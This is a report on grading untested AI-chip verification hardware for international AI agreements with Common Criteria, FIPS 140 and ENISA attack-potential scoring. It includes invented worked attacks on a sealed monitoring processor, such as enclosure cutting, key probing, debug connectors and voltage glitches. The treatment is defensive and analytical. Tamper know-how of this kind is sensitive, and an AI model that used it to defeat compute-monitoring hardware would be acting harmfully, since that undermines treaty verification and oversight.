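# Common Criteria attack potential ratings as a way to grade untested AI verification hardware

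## Why AI verification hardware needs a performance estimate

AI verification hardware is equipment that lets one party to an agreement check how another party uses its AI chips. It matters most for agreements between states. Training a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, takes thousands of specialized chips (accelerators, often called GPUs) running for months, and a promise to limit such training is worth little if nobody can confirm it. But the chips and any device that monitors them are on the territory of the state being checked, called the host state. If the host state wants to cheat, it has physical access to the device and plenty of time to tamper with it.

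No AI verification hardware has a track record against a state. Two certification systems, the Common Criteria (an international standard) and FIPS 140 (a US and Canadian government standard), grade how well other secure devices, such as smartcards and the modules that guard cryptographic keys, resist attack. Their grades are the obvious substitute when a treaty designer needs a performance figure and has no record to base it on. Whether a grade can provide that figure depends on what the hardware is for and what kind of figure the designer needs.

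### The proposed devices

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say inspectors must confirm that declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centers or hidden ones. Devices attached to chips can help check declared uses and rule out undeclared uses in known data centers, but they can't help find hidden data centers.

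The most ambitious design puts a small monitoring computer next to the accelerator, inside a tamper-protected enclosure. Petrie and Aarne (2025) call it a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, in *Part II* of a three-part study. The monitoring computer (the "guarantee processor") reads data from the accelerator, checks it against agreed rules, such as a ceiling on the number of operations in a training run, and signs a certificate of compliance. The owner can show that certificate to others without revealing the model. Without the enclosure, the host state could rewire the board and feed the processor false data. A tamper-evident enclosure keeps traces of intrusion for an inspector to find later, while a tamper-responsive one reacts immediately, usually by erasing its keys, and in this design by permanently disabling the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence enough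 for verification, as long as tampering with a large number of devices could not go unnoticed. They want tamper response where the agreement includes commitments about future use, since traces would not deter a state that has decided to break out openly. They also describe a hybrid in which the device derives its secret key from physical measurements of the enclosure, so disturbing the enclosure corrupts the key and the device can no longer sign anything.

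Attestation needs no separate device, because the chip itself holds a secret key in protected memory and uses it to sign a record of the software it loaded at start-up. In fuller versions, a second key signs the code and data loaded later. An auditor with the detailed logs can check them against the signatures. Attestation is relatively quick to deploy because some chips already have the feature, but the evidence is reliable only if the key stays secret. Petrie and Aarne doubt that the key's protection would survive a sophisticated actor with unrestricted physical access. In one common attack, the attacker replaces the chip's firmware and disturbs the supply voltage just as the chip checks the firmware's signature, so that the check wrongly passes. When they wrote, in April 2025, NVIDIA did not claim that the confidential-computing feature on its accelerators could withstand sophisticated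 physical tampering. The owner can also run other software and produce no record at all, so attestation can support verification but cannot stop a forbidden workload.

A more traditional approach is to leave the chips as they are and monitor the space around them. Nuclear inspectors have long used tamper-evident seals and round-the-clock cameras, and most data centers already have the cameras. Petrie and Aarne concede that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but they think it would be hard to do this to a large fraction of a data center's accelerators without anyone noticing. Baker and colleagues would add network taps and analog sensors, both of which work from outside the chip. The taps would intercept the data that chips exchange, and the readings from sensors such as power meters should match the work the host state has declared.

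### Detection probability

A device's detection probability is the chance that the other parties notice a violation, given that one takes place. It does not include how likely the host state is to cheat or how often the device raises false alarms. It also depends on the violation. A power meter that would almost certainly expose an undeclared training run on ten thousand chips might miss one on fifty chips.

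Nobody proposes to rely on one device. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features on the chip, network taps, analog sensors, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They call these layers "largely independent", and that claim carries much of the weight. If layers fail independently, a violation goes unnoticed only when it gets past every one of them, so the chances of escape multiply. For layers with detection probabilities p1, p2 and so on, the combined detection probability is

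1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3)…

As an invented example, suppose a sealed monitoring processor would catch a given violation with probability 0.5, power sensors with probability 0.4 and a whistleblower program with probability 0.3. All three miss the violation with probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21. The combined detection probability is therefore 0.79, although no single layer's exceeds 0.5.

The formula explains why treaty designers want a precise number for each layer. If the monitoring processor's figure is known only to lie between 0.1 and 0.9, the combined probability in the example could be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.96. A host state weighing its odds of getting caught could reasonably judge the treaty differently at each end of that range, and so could its rivals. Baker and colleagues point out that states may refuse to limit their own AI programs if they cannot trust that others will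 do the same. Designers can also use the numbers to decide where to spend money. Raising the monitoring processor's figure from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts the total to about 0.87, whereas adding 0.2 to the whistleblower program's figure lifts it to 0.85.

The rule's weak point is its assumption that layers fail independently. For two layers that each have a detection probability of 0.6, the rule gives a combined probability of 0.84. But if both rely on the same kind of signing chip, and an attack on that chip always defeats both or neither, the true figure is still 0.6. The same problem arises when counting devices. If opening one sealed server carried an independent 1 percent risk of leaving a visible trace, a state that opened 500 of them would leave at least one trace with a probability above 99 percent. But if the state has found a technique that leaves no trace, it can open all 500 without leaving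 one. The argument that a state could not tamper with a whole data center unnoticed depends largely on which of these cases is true.

### Three meanings of "untested"

Detection probabilities normally come from trials or experience, but people who write about verification hardware often call it untested. This can mean that no laboratory has examined a device, that nobody has used it in the field, or that no state has tried to defeat it. One kind of testing does not substitute for the others.

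Some simple checks are already in use. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it will require cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its data center GPUs to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which had until then been largely optional. Operators use it to verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Deployed checks can also fail when no one has attacked them. NVIDIA has warned customers that attestation can fail on its Hopper generation of GPUs after a routine repair that permanently switches off faulty memory channels. The repair changes the physical measurements that attestation verifies, and older driver software does not recognize the change as legitimate. Under a treaty, such a failure would look like a violation until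 somebody explained it.

We can learn little from that kind of experience about how the hardware would withstand an attack by a state. Most customers have no reason to take their own servers apart, and a state that found a way in would have every reason to keep it secret. The absence of publicly known breaks is weak evidence of security for the same reason. Petrie and Aarne say that nobody has publicly broken the best tamper-responsive devices on the market, but that it is unclear how those devices would fare against state-backed attackers. Someone did break an older coprocessor from IBM, one of the makers of these devices.

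Certification addresses only the laboratory gap. A vendor submits a device and claims a level of security for it. A licensed laboratory, independent of the vendor, tests whether the device meets the claim, and a certification body, usually a government agency, reviews the laboratory's findings and issues the certificate. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) page describes this process for FIPS 140. Accredited laboratories test each product, and a program run by the US standards agency NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security reviews every submission. Each certified product receives one of four levels, which NIST (2026) describes on its certificates as "increasing, qualitative levels of security". The Common Criteria instead base the grade on points for the effort an attack requires, a measure called attack potential. Both results are resistance grades, which rank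 how well a device withstands attack but are not probabilities.

### How mature the tamper protection is

In their proposal for verification hardware, Petrie and Aarne suggest that a process similar to FIPS 140 certification could measure the security of the guarantee processor. They also draw on FIPS 140 for evidence that strong enclosures are possible. Manufacturers have protected cryptographic coprocessors with such enclosures for decades, and in April 2025 IBM and a smaller company, Private Machines, between them sold four devices with the top rating, Level 4. Neither company publishes much about how its protection works. The designs would also have to change for an AI accelerator, because the enclosure has to fit hardware of a different shape and let out a lot of heat.

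Petrie and Aarne want devices ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the large data centers that companies plan to build before 2030. They roughly estimate that hardware built into the accelerator would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unmonitored chips from frontier AI work, counting from when a manufacturer starts on it in earnest. Adding the changes to all leading designs would take one to four years, and the older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to fall out of use, a figure based on an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI. A manufacturer that had begun in April 2025 would finish between the end of 2028 and early 2033. The 2027 date is plausible only for devices that technicians retrofit to existing accelerators. An attacker can more easily separate these devices from the chip they monitor, so their security depends more on the enclosure. A tamper-evident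 enclosure is the first project on Petrie and Aarne's list of remaining work.

Three months later, Baker and colleagues wrote more bluntly that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested". They expect that a state could probably get around both the on-chip and the off-chip layers until research makes substantial progress, and they list tamper-proof server enclosures among the open problems. They believe the problems have plausible solutions, and they call for pilot programs and for red teaming, in which friendly experts attack a design to find its flaws. The layers that rely on people are closer to ready, but the paper's summary lists their effectiveness as "unclear". A designer using the formula today would therefore have to guess every term.

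### What holds a certificate today

Some AI hardware has undergone laboratory testing. In early December 2026, NIST's list of active FIPS 140 certificates included an AI accelerator and several components of the kind that verification proposals would build on.

| Product | Certificate | Date | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU | 5446 | July 28, 2026 | An AI accelerator |
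| NVIDIA Vera PSC | 5600 | November 23, 2026 | A security engine embedded in NVIDIA hardware |
| Private Machines ENFORCER R2 | 5569 | November 9, 2026 | From one of the two sellers of Level 4 devices |
| Amazon Nitro Card Security Engine | 5310 | June 4, 2026 | Part of a system that uses network cards as a security boundary |
| AMD ASP coprocessor ("Turin") | 5085 | October 22, 2025 | The security processor of a server CPU |

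The H100 earned a FIPS 140 certificate at Level 2 of four, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement by Corsec, the consultancy that guided NVIDIA through the process. This is an overall level, and the chip's physical protection may be rated differently. Apple, for example, labels some of its modules Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security. *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*, from the certification data site sec-certs, shows the H100 under test from February 22, 2024, so the certificate took about 29 months. Epoch AI estimates that a generation of accelerators drops out of frontier work roughly three to four years after its successor arrives, so a 29-month wait uses up a good part of the period in which the chip would matter to a treaty.

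None of the active certificates that NIST has issued since mid-October 2024 names NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, AMD's Instinct accelerators or Google's TPUs. No NVIDIA product is among the 225 displayed on NIST's *IUT List* (2026), which shows what laboratories were testing on November 28. An NVIDIA product could still have been under test, because vendors may ask for their entries to stay hidden, or it could be at the next stage, in which the program reviews the laboratory's report.

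NVIDIA also holds a Common Criteria certificate, but it has little bearing on treaties because it covers virtualization software for the company's DRIVE vehicle platform, not an accelerator. The Dutch certification scheme issued it in February 2026 after an evaluation by the laboratory SGS Brightsight, according to sec-certs' entry *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* (2026).

None of these certificates covers a device meant to show one state what another is doing with its chips. The H100's certificate covers the design and implementation of a cryptographic module, which a laboratory can confirm without checking whether a host state could give the chip a false account of its workload. A laboratory cannot grade guarantee processors or tamper-evident server enclosures until they are built, and in 2025 their designers had little more than a prototype that measures power use.

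## How the Common Criteria scores an attack

To grade a device under the Common Criteria, an evaluation laboratory searches for ways to break it, gives each successful attack points for its attack potential (the effort it requires), and checks whether any was too easy for the level the vendor has claimed. The scoring rules are public, so we can work out on paper what a grade would mean for a monitoring processor.

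Annex B of the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (CEM:2022) gives the rules for scoring an attack. Laboratories follow this handbook when they apply the Common Criteria. Government agencies from twelve countries, including the US National Security Agency, contributed to it.

### The five factors

An attack's score is the sum of its points for five factors: the time it takes, the attackers' expertise, their knowledge of the device, the access they need to it, and their equipment. The points cover the whole effort, from noticing that a weakness may exist to carrying out the attack. Elapsed time scores between 0 and 19 points:

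| Time needed, up to | 1 day | 1 week | 2 weeks | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months | 4 months | 5 months | 6 months | Longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 |

The other four factors have named levels:

| Factor | Level | Points | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | No particular expertise |
| | Proficient | 3 | Familiar with the security behavior of this type of product |
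| | Expert | 6 | Knows the underlying algorithms and hardware, the classic attacks and the techniques for devising new ones |
| | Multiple experts | 8 | Separate steps need experts in different fields |
| Knowledge of the device | Public | 0 | Available to anyone, for example on the internet |
| | Restricted | 3 | The developer shares it with other organizations under non-disclosure agreements |
| | Sensitive | 7 | Only specified teams at the developer have it |
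| | Critical | 11 | Only a few individuals have it |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited | 0 | No risk of detection during access, and no trouble getting enough devices |
| | Easy | 1 | Less than a day of access and fewer than 10 devices |
| | Moderate | 4 | Less than a month of access and fewer than 100 devices |
| | Difficult | 10 | At least a month of access or at least 100 devices |
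| | None | no value | The available window is too small for the attack |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 | Readily available |
| | Specialized | 4 | Obtainable without undue effort, such as power-analysis tools |
| | Bespoke | 7 | Custom-made, restricted in distribution or very expensive |
| | Multiple bespoke | 9 | Separate steps need different kinds of bespoke equipment |

The points for time stop rising after six months, so an attack that takes seven months and one that takes five years both score 19 for time. A larger team does not automatically score higher either. Several proficient people still count as "proficient", and "multiple experts" applies only when the experts' fields are strictly different, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography.

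The Common Criteria scores knowledge of the device separately from general expertise. An expert in tamper-detecting meshes may not know how a particular manufacturer lays out its mesh. If the manufacturer publishes the design, that knowledge scores 0, however intricate the design is.

The window of opportunity is the only factor that accounts for the attackers' risk of getting caught. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board notes that long access to a device may make detection more likely, and attacks that need such access score higher. The factor also covers the number of devices the attackers use up, because a failed attempt often destroys the device. When the window is too small for the attack, the laboratory enters "none" and treats the attack as impossible in the device's intended setting. In one of the board's examples, an attack on a secret key takes two weeks, but the key changes every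 week. In another, regular patrols would discover an intruder who needs two weeks at the device.

Attackers can often trade one factor for another. A guide to the method from IPA, the agency that runs Japan's certification scheme, uses password guessing as an example. A layman can try passwords one after another for a long time, or a proficient attacker can do it quickly with many computers. The two routes exploit the same weakness but may score differently, so the laboratory has to score every plausible route, and the easiest one decides whether the device passes.

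### From points to a level

Each attack falls into one of five bands based on its total score. The bands correspond to levels of AVA_VAN, the five-step scale vendors use to claim resistance to attackers of a given strength.

| Points | Attack potential required | Levels the device can still meet if the attack succeeds | Levels it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | none | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 |
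| 14–19 | Moderate | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 |
| 20–24 | High | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 |
| 25 and above | Beyond High | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | none |

"High" describes the attacker. A device at level 5 must resist attackers of High potential, so any attack that works against it must score at least 25, which puts it beyond their ability. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board gives the example of a vendor that claims level 5 for a product, which then falls to an attack scoring 21 points. That attack needs High potential, so the product resists attackers only up to Moderate and fails. One such attack is enough to fail a product, because the laboratory does not average it with harder ones or offset it against the dozens of attacks that the product withstood.

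Levels 1 and 2 both require resistance to Basic attackers but differ in how thoroughly the laboratory searches for weaknesses. Level 3 requires resistance to Enhanced-Basic attackers and level 4 to Moderate ones.

Product descriptions often give a different number, the evaluation assurance level (EAL), which runs from 1 to 7. An EAL is a package of requirements for documentation, development, testing and resistance to attack. EAL4 includes AVA_VAN level 3, EAL5 includes level 4, and only EAL6 and EAL7 include level 5. But vendors may add stricter requirements to a package, so a product certified at EAL4 may also have met AVA_VAN level 5. The AVA_VAN level is therefore the relevant number for verification hardware.

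IPA uses two example attacks on an ordinary IT product to show how much the score depends on what is already on the internet. In the first, an expert (6 points) adapts an attack tool found online (4) and succeeds within two weeks (2). All other factors score 0, so the total is 12 points, or Enhanced-Basic, and the product can pass at EAL1 to EAL3 but not at EAL4. In the second, someone has published a tool that works without changes. A proficient person (3) can then succeed within a day using standard equipment, so the attack scores only 3 points and the product fails at every level.

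### How the laboratory finds and tests attacks

The laboratory searches more thoroughly for attacks when the claimed level is higher. At level 1 it searches public sources for known weaknesses. From level 2 it also studies the vendor's documents, and from level 3 it should also read conference papers and university theses. At levels 4 and 5 it must set out a method in advance and work through all the design evidence, including the implementation.

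Level 5 adds little to this search. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board copied the level 5 instructions from level 4 as far as possible and changed the strength of the attacker. An earlier version of the methodology had no instructions for level 5, so Sweden's certification body, CSEC, wrote its own. It remarked in *Scheme Note 11* (2013) that the Common Criteria described the two levels identically except for the attack potential.

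Annex B lists general kinds of attack that the laboratory should consider, and most of them clearly apply to a monitoring processor. Bypassing means getting around a protection, for instance by running a workload where the processor cannot detect it. Tampering includes probing the wires inside the device, disturbing its power supply or clock, and replacing the whole device. Monitoring includes working out a secret key from the device's power consumption. The list also covers direct attacks, such as guessing passwords, and misuse caused by poor user instructions.

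A flaw counts only if it undermines a protection that the vendor claims in the Security Target, the document that describes the product and its protections. IPA's example is a flaw that lets an attacker put a product out of service, which is not a vulnerability in this sense unless it compromises a claimed protection. A monitoring processor's Security Target would therefore have to include the protection that matters to a treaty, namely that the host state cannot make the device certify a false account of its chips' workload. The vulnerability analysis also excludes weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. The laboratory checks that the device implements its signature algorithm correctly, but a mathematical break of that algorithm would not affect the score.

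The laboratory also excludes attacks that the device's surroundings would prevent. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) gives the example of a site that admits only authorized users, which may rule out tampering. That assumption is reasonable for a bank's server room, but under a treaty the authorized users would work for the host state, so the Security Target for verification hardware could not rely on it.

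For the attacks that remain, the laboratory goes through these steps:

1. It writes out each attack as a scenario.
2. It analyzes the scenario on paper and estimates the points.
3. Where the analysis leaves doubt, it tries the attack on the device, which is called penetration testing.
4. It separates the attacks that succeeded from those that did not.
5. It compares the score of each successful attack with the claimed level.

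The laboratory can skip the calculation when an attack is so hard or so easy that the exact score would clearly not change the result. After a successful test, it recalculates the score from the effort its staff actually spent.

The laboratory does not always complete an attack. It might recover part of a secret key by measurement and then argue that an attacker could find the rest by trying every remaining possibility. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board allows this if the complete attack is clearly realistic, and notes that evaluators will often estimate the effort of the final stage. Part of the score is then a forecast, which the laboratory has to justify in its technical report.

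The same report also lists, as residual vulnerabilities, any attacks that work but score above the claimed band. At level 5, these are attacks that need more than High potential. The laboratory is not required to look for them. FMV, the Swedish defense agency that hosts CSEC, says that evaluators tend to disregard attacks two or more bands above the claimed level, and that they typically never recognize the hardest ones as potential vulnerabilities. A report may therefore list no residual vulnerabilities only because nobody searched for harder attacks.

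If a device fails, the national certification scheme decides whether to let the vendor fix the weakness and continue, or to end the evaluation and require a new submission.

### Scoring an attack on a sealed monitoring processor

Suppose a vendor submits a sealed monitoring processor and claims AVA_VAN level 5. The laboratory finds that an attacker could cut into the enclosure without triggering its sensors, place a probe on an internal connection and read out the signing key. The attacker could then forge compliance certificates for any workload. The details are invented, but the point values come from the tables above.

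| Factor | What the attack needs | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Two months from first idea to working attack | 7 |
| Expertise | Specialists in hardware manipulation and in cryptography | 8 |
| Knowledge of the device | The layout of the enclosure's sensors, known only to certain teams at the manufacturer | 7 |
| Window of opportunity | Less than a month with the devices, and several dozen of them, since early attempts destroy some | 4 |
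| Equipment | A custom-built cutting and probing rig | 7 |
| **Total** | | **33** |

The attackers can do much of the work, such as building the rig, without a device in front of them, so the attack can take two months even though they have access to a device for less than a month.

At 33 points the attack is Beyond High, so the device passes level 5 as long as no easier attack succeeds. It passes even though the laboratory knows how to break it, and would pass if the attack worked every time. The laboratory records the attack in the technical report as a residual vulnerability.

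Suppose the laboratory also finds a test connector that the manufacturer forgot to disable. An expert (6) with information that the manufacturer gives its business partners (3) could exploit it within a month (4), using specialized equipment (4) and a few hours with a handful of devices (1). This attack scores 18, which is Moderate, so the device fails levels 4 and 5 however strong its enclosure is.

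The score of 33 can also fall after certification. If someone leaked the sensor layout online, knowledge of the device would score 0 instead of 7 and the total would fall to 26, which is still Beyond High. If a company then began selling a suitable probing rig, equipment would fall from 7 to 4 and the total to 23. A laboratory scoring the same attack would then have to fail the device at level 5. IPA warns evaluators about this and tells them to use current information instead of relying on experience with similar products. A certificate records how difficult the known attacks were when the laboratory examined the device, so a treaty that relied on certificates for years would need somebody to repeat the scoring.

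### Where motivation comes in

Annex B describes attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation, but the scoring table has no row for motivation. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board explains that motivation can refer to several things, none of them easy to turn into points. It can suggest how likely an attack is, but it is hard to derive a probability from it unless an attack is either imminent or not expected at all. It can reflect the value of what the device protects, but that value is subjective. It can also indicate how much expertise and money attackers are willing to commit, since highly motivated attackers are likely to acquire whatever they need.

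Motivation instead affects the choice of level, before the laboratory starts work. Whoever writes the Security Target, or a protection profile, which sets requirements for a whole type of product, chooses the level. The writer lists the attacks that must not succeed, scores each one with the same table and takes the highest result. If the hardest attack is rated Moderate, the product needs at least level 4. The board adds that the writer of a protection profile may be able to quantify the attackers' motivation, because the writer knows more about where the product will operate. The parties to an AI treaty could write such a profile for monitoring processors and would then have to agree on how determined a host state might be.

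The score leaves out the likelihood of an attack, but this does not make it less useful for estimating detection probability, which assumes that a violation occurs. It also leaves out how much the attackers are willing to spend, which matters more. The score measures how much effort an attack takes, and whether that effort would deter attackers depends on who they are. Two months of work by several experts is a serious obstacle for a criminal gang but may be a small project for an intelligence agency.

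### How firm the numbers are

The Common Criteria Maintenance Board instructs laboratories to use the method in Annex B whenever they need to calculate attack potential, unless the certification body requires a different one. The annex is nevertheless labelled "informative", which in a standard normally means guidance rather than a requirement. The Board also concedes that the point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies and environments.

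The laboratory can also choose a value between two levels of a table when a factor falls near their boundary. For example, an attack that uses up twenty devices might get 2 or 3 points for window of opportunity instead of 1 or 4. A point or two can decide the result when the total is 24, but it matters little when the total is 33.

Even the board's own worked example is not quite consistent. In it, a login is protected by a code of four to six different digits, with simple sequences such as 3456 forbidden. In the worst case the user picks four digits, which leaves 5,026 possible codes. The terminal locks for an hour after six failed attempts, but an attacker can avoid this by making no more than five every five minutes, or 60 an hour. Finding the right code then takes about 42 hours on average. A layman could do it with standard equipment and no inside knowledge, so the attack scores only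 1 point for elapsed time and 1 for window of opportunity, since the board describes the access as "easy". The total should be 2, but the board gives it as 1. The board also says this total is too low to count as Basic, although the Basic band begins at 0. Neither error changes the outcome, since the login would fail at every level.

The 42 hours in the same example are an average. An attacker who tried for one hour would have about a 1.2 percent chance of getting in, and the score does not reflect that chance. The board acknowledges that the basic model leaves out attacks that rely on unlikely events. The laboratory may cite such attacks as a reason to depart from the calculated rating, but it has no formula for the adjustment. This gap matters for verification hardware because a host state with thousands of monitoring processors could repeat an attack that rarely works until it succeeded,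 if the failures went unnoticed.

The board also warns that weaknesses can combine. Several flaws may each require High attack potential or more when scored separately, but if one makes another easier to exploit, the device as a whole may deserve a lower rating than any single score suggests. Again, there is no rule for the size of the reduction, and the result depends largely on whether the laboratory thinks of the combination.

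The 2025 errata did not change any of this. Version 1.2, issued on October 15, 2025, is 263 pages long, and the latest version is mandatory according to the official Common Criteria website. Its four entries on the text of Annex B correct cross-references and do not change either scoring table. Other entries correct the instructions for level 5, which were missing a step and directed laboratories to the wrong part of the annex for the scoring method. The CCUF (2026), a forum of Common Criteria users, reported in March 2026 that having to consult such a long list of corrections had caused its members significant difficulty. Two months later, ISO/IEC published a new edition of the part of the Common Criteria that defines the AVA_VAN levels, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026). The scoring method is in a separate standard, ISO/IEC 18045.

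The adjustments for particular technologies are most extensive for smartcards and similar chips. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives them separate scoring rules in *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025).

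## How laboratories rate secure hardware in practice

At the two highest AVA_VAN levels, European laboratories rate secure chips and sealed hardware with specialized tables instead of the general scoring table. The EU's certification scheme has a separate table for each, with different factors and pass marks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) requires laboratories to use version 2 of both tables for every certification that begins on or after December 29, 2025. A sealed AI monitoring unit would most likely fall under the table for "hardware devices with security boxes". The chip inside it would fall under the more detailed table for smartcards, which also covers passport chips, SIM cards and the security chips in PCs.

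### The smartcard table

The smartcard table splits every attack into two phases, identification and exploitation. In identification, an attacker devises the attack, shows that it works, and produces a script of step-by-step instructions. In exploitation, an attacker repeats the attack on another device of the same type. The laboratory assumes that this is a different attacker who uses the script, and it adds the points for the two phases. ENISA explains that people who rely on certificates need to know how difficult an attack is once somebody has published the script online.

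| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Under a day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under a week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under a month | 3 | 6 |
| | Over a month | 5 | 8 |
| | Over four months (by extrapolation only) | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Multiple experts | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the device | Public | 0 | 0 |
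| | Restricted | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive | 4 | 3 |
| | Critical | 6 | 5 |
| | Critical+ (only a few individuals have it) | 9 | impractical |
| Devices needed | Fewer than 10 | 0 | 0 |
| | Fewer than 30 | 1 | 2 |
| | Fewer than 100 | 2 | 4 |
| | More than 100 | 3 | 6 |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard (up to €10,000) | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialized (€10,000 to €200,000) | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke (over €200,000) | 5 | 6 |
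| | Multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 |
| Special test samples | Public or not needed | 0 | – |
| | Restricted | 2 | – |
| | Sensitive | 5 | – |
| | Critical | 9 | – |

A device's rating depends on the score of the easiest successful attack on it. A score of 31 or more earns the rating High, 25 to 30 Moderate, 21 to 24 Enhanced-Basic, and 16 to 20 Basic. A score of 15 or less earns no rating. Unlike the bands in the general table, these labels name the strongest attackers the device resists, so a device rated High passes AVA_VAN level 5.

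Smartcard ratings replace the general table's window of opportunity with the number of devices needed. ENISA assumes that attackers can obtain devices and study them for as long as they like, which fairly describes a host state. But without the window of opportunity, a smartcard score leaves out the risk of getting caught.

An attack that needs too many devices counts as impractical, and the device gets the rating High for it. The limit depends on n, the number of devices the manufacturer expects to build. It is the lower of 2,000 and n/(1 + (log n)²) for identification, and the lower of 500 and n/(1 + (log n)³) for exploitation. With 20,000 devices, the limits are 1,025 and 248. Such limits suit bank cards, which a criminal has to collect a few at a time. A host state with tens of thousands of monitoring processors on its territory could sacrifice 2,000 of them to perfect an attack that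 then needed few resources to repeat on the rest, and its main difficulty would be explaining the losses to inspectors.

ENISA sorts equipment mainly by purchase price. A workstation for disturbing a chip's supply voltage is standard, a microprobing station is specialized, and a high-end focused ion beam machine, which can cut and rewire a chip's circuits, is bespoke. The price classes are a guide, and a laboratory may put a bespoke machine in a lower class if attackers could rent one.

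The last factor covers special samples that the manufacturer lends to the laboratory. Some run any test software the evaluators choose, and others contain a secret key that the evaluators already know. These samples save a great deal of time, because firing a laser at an ordinary chip to find its weak spots may trigger a defense that disables the chip, while a special sample lets the search continue. Real attackers would have to steal such a sample or get it from an insider, so the laboratory adds up to 9 points to the attack's score, depending on how closely the manufacturer guards the samples. The laboratory also scores the attack for an attacker without the sample, and the lower total normally counts.

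### The evidence behind a top grade

ENISA expects testing a new chip at level 5 to take about three person-months, not counting the vulnerability analysis that comes first. For a product built on an already certified chip, it expects testing to take one to three person-months. These figures are guidance, but a laboratory that departs from them must explain why to the certification body.

Many attacks on a well-protected chip would take longer than that, so the laboratory extrapolates from partial results. To award the points for more than four months, it needs measurements that show how the time grows. Intuition or a lucky success is not enough. If the manufacturer disputes a well-founded extrapolation, the laboratory has to run more tests, and these must not replace other planned attacks. Evaluators also often estimate the exploitation phase instead of carrying it out.

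Laboratories need a convention for rating the time taken by attacks that succeed only by chance. *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025), a guide from the industry association GlobalPlatform for laboratories that test chips for connected devices, uses the smartcard points and counts the time an attacker needs for a 50 percent chance of success. GlobalPlatform also requires a laboratory to run the test, rather than rely on its analysis alone, whenever that analysis puts an attack just above the pass mark.

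The laboratory justifies each value in its technical report, and the manufacturer can challenge the values before certification. The two discuss them with the certification body, which decides if the two cannot agree. The certification body also decides when a type of attack no longer counts as new. From then on, the effort of inventing it earns no points, so an unchanged device can score lower in a later evaluation. ENISA's public document only outlines the attacks. To check a score, an outsider would also need the detailed descriptions and the example ratings that laboratories use for comparison, which the certification bodies hold.

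### Rescoring the attack on the monitoring processor

The invented attack, in which specialists cut into a sealed monitoring processor and read out its signing key, scored 33 points on the general table. Scoring it on the smartcard table also requires an assumption about the second phase, which here is that one expert with the script and the same custom-built rig could repeat the attack within a month.

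| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Two months | 5 | Under a month | 6 |
| Expertise | Specialists in two fields | 7 | One expert | 4 |
| Knowledge of the device | Sensor layout, known to certain teams | 4 | In the script | 0 |
| Devices needed | Fewer than 30 | 1 | Fewer than 10 | 0 |
| Equipment | Custom-built rig | 5 | The same rig | 6 |
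| **Total** | | **22** | | **16** |

The total is 38, which is rated High, so the device still passes level 5. If the attackers used up 30 to 99 devices while devising the attack, the total would be 39. A leak of the sensor layout would reduce the score to 34, which is still High. If a company then sold a suitable rig for less than €200,000, the score would fall to 30 and the device would fail level 5. The general table gives the same pass or fail result at each stage.

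The split into phases makes the danger of a shared key much easier to see. ENISA generally allows no exploitation points if the attackers obtain a master key that all devices share, because the script can include the key. If every monitoring processor signed with the same key, the attack would score 22 instead of 38, and the device would fail level 4 as well as level 5.

GlobalPlatform's worked examples show the same effect for a voltage glitch, the attack on firmware checks that Petrie and Aarne describe. The glitch scores 13 if it exposes a secret shared by all chips of that type, and 20 if the attacker has to repeat it on every chip.

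A host state would complete identification once but repeat exploitation for each device it defeated. The total does not reflect this. An attack with 30 points for identification and 8 for exploitation would also score 38, but it would be much easier to repeat across a data center. Treaty designers would learn more from the two subtotals than from the sum.

### Devices with security boxes

The second table is for equipment made of several components in a protective housing. The EU product law *Critical Products with Digital Elements* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) describes such devices as multi-component hardware that securely handles sensitive data or performs cryptographic operations. Its examples are payment terminals, the tachographs that record truck drivers' hours, and hardware security modules, which guard cryptographic keys. A sealed AI monitoring unit most resembles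 a hardware security module.

ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) distinguishes three physical scales of attack: macroscopic attacks on the enclosure, micro-scale attacks on a circuit board and the connections between its chips, and nano-scale attacks on the inside of a chip. An attack on a monitoring unit could involve all three. The laboratory scores the whole route once, from preparation until the attacker reaches something the device is supposed to protect, so opening the box alone does not count as a completed attack.

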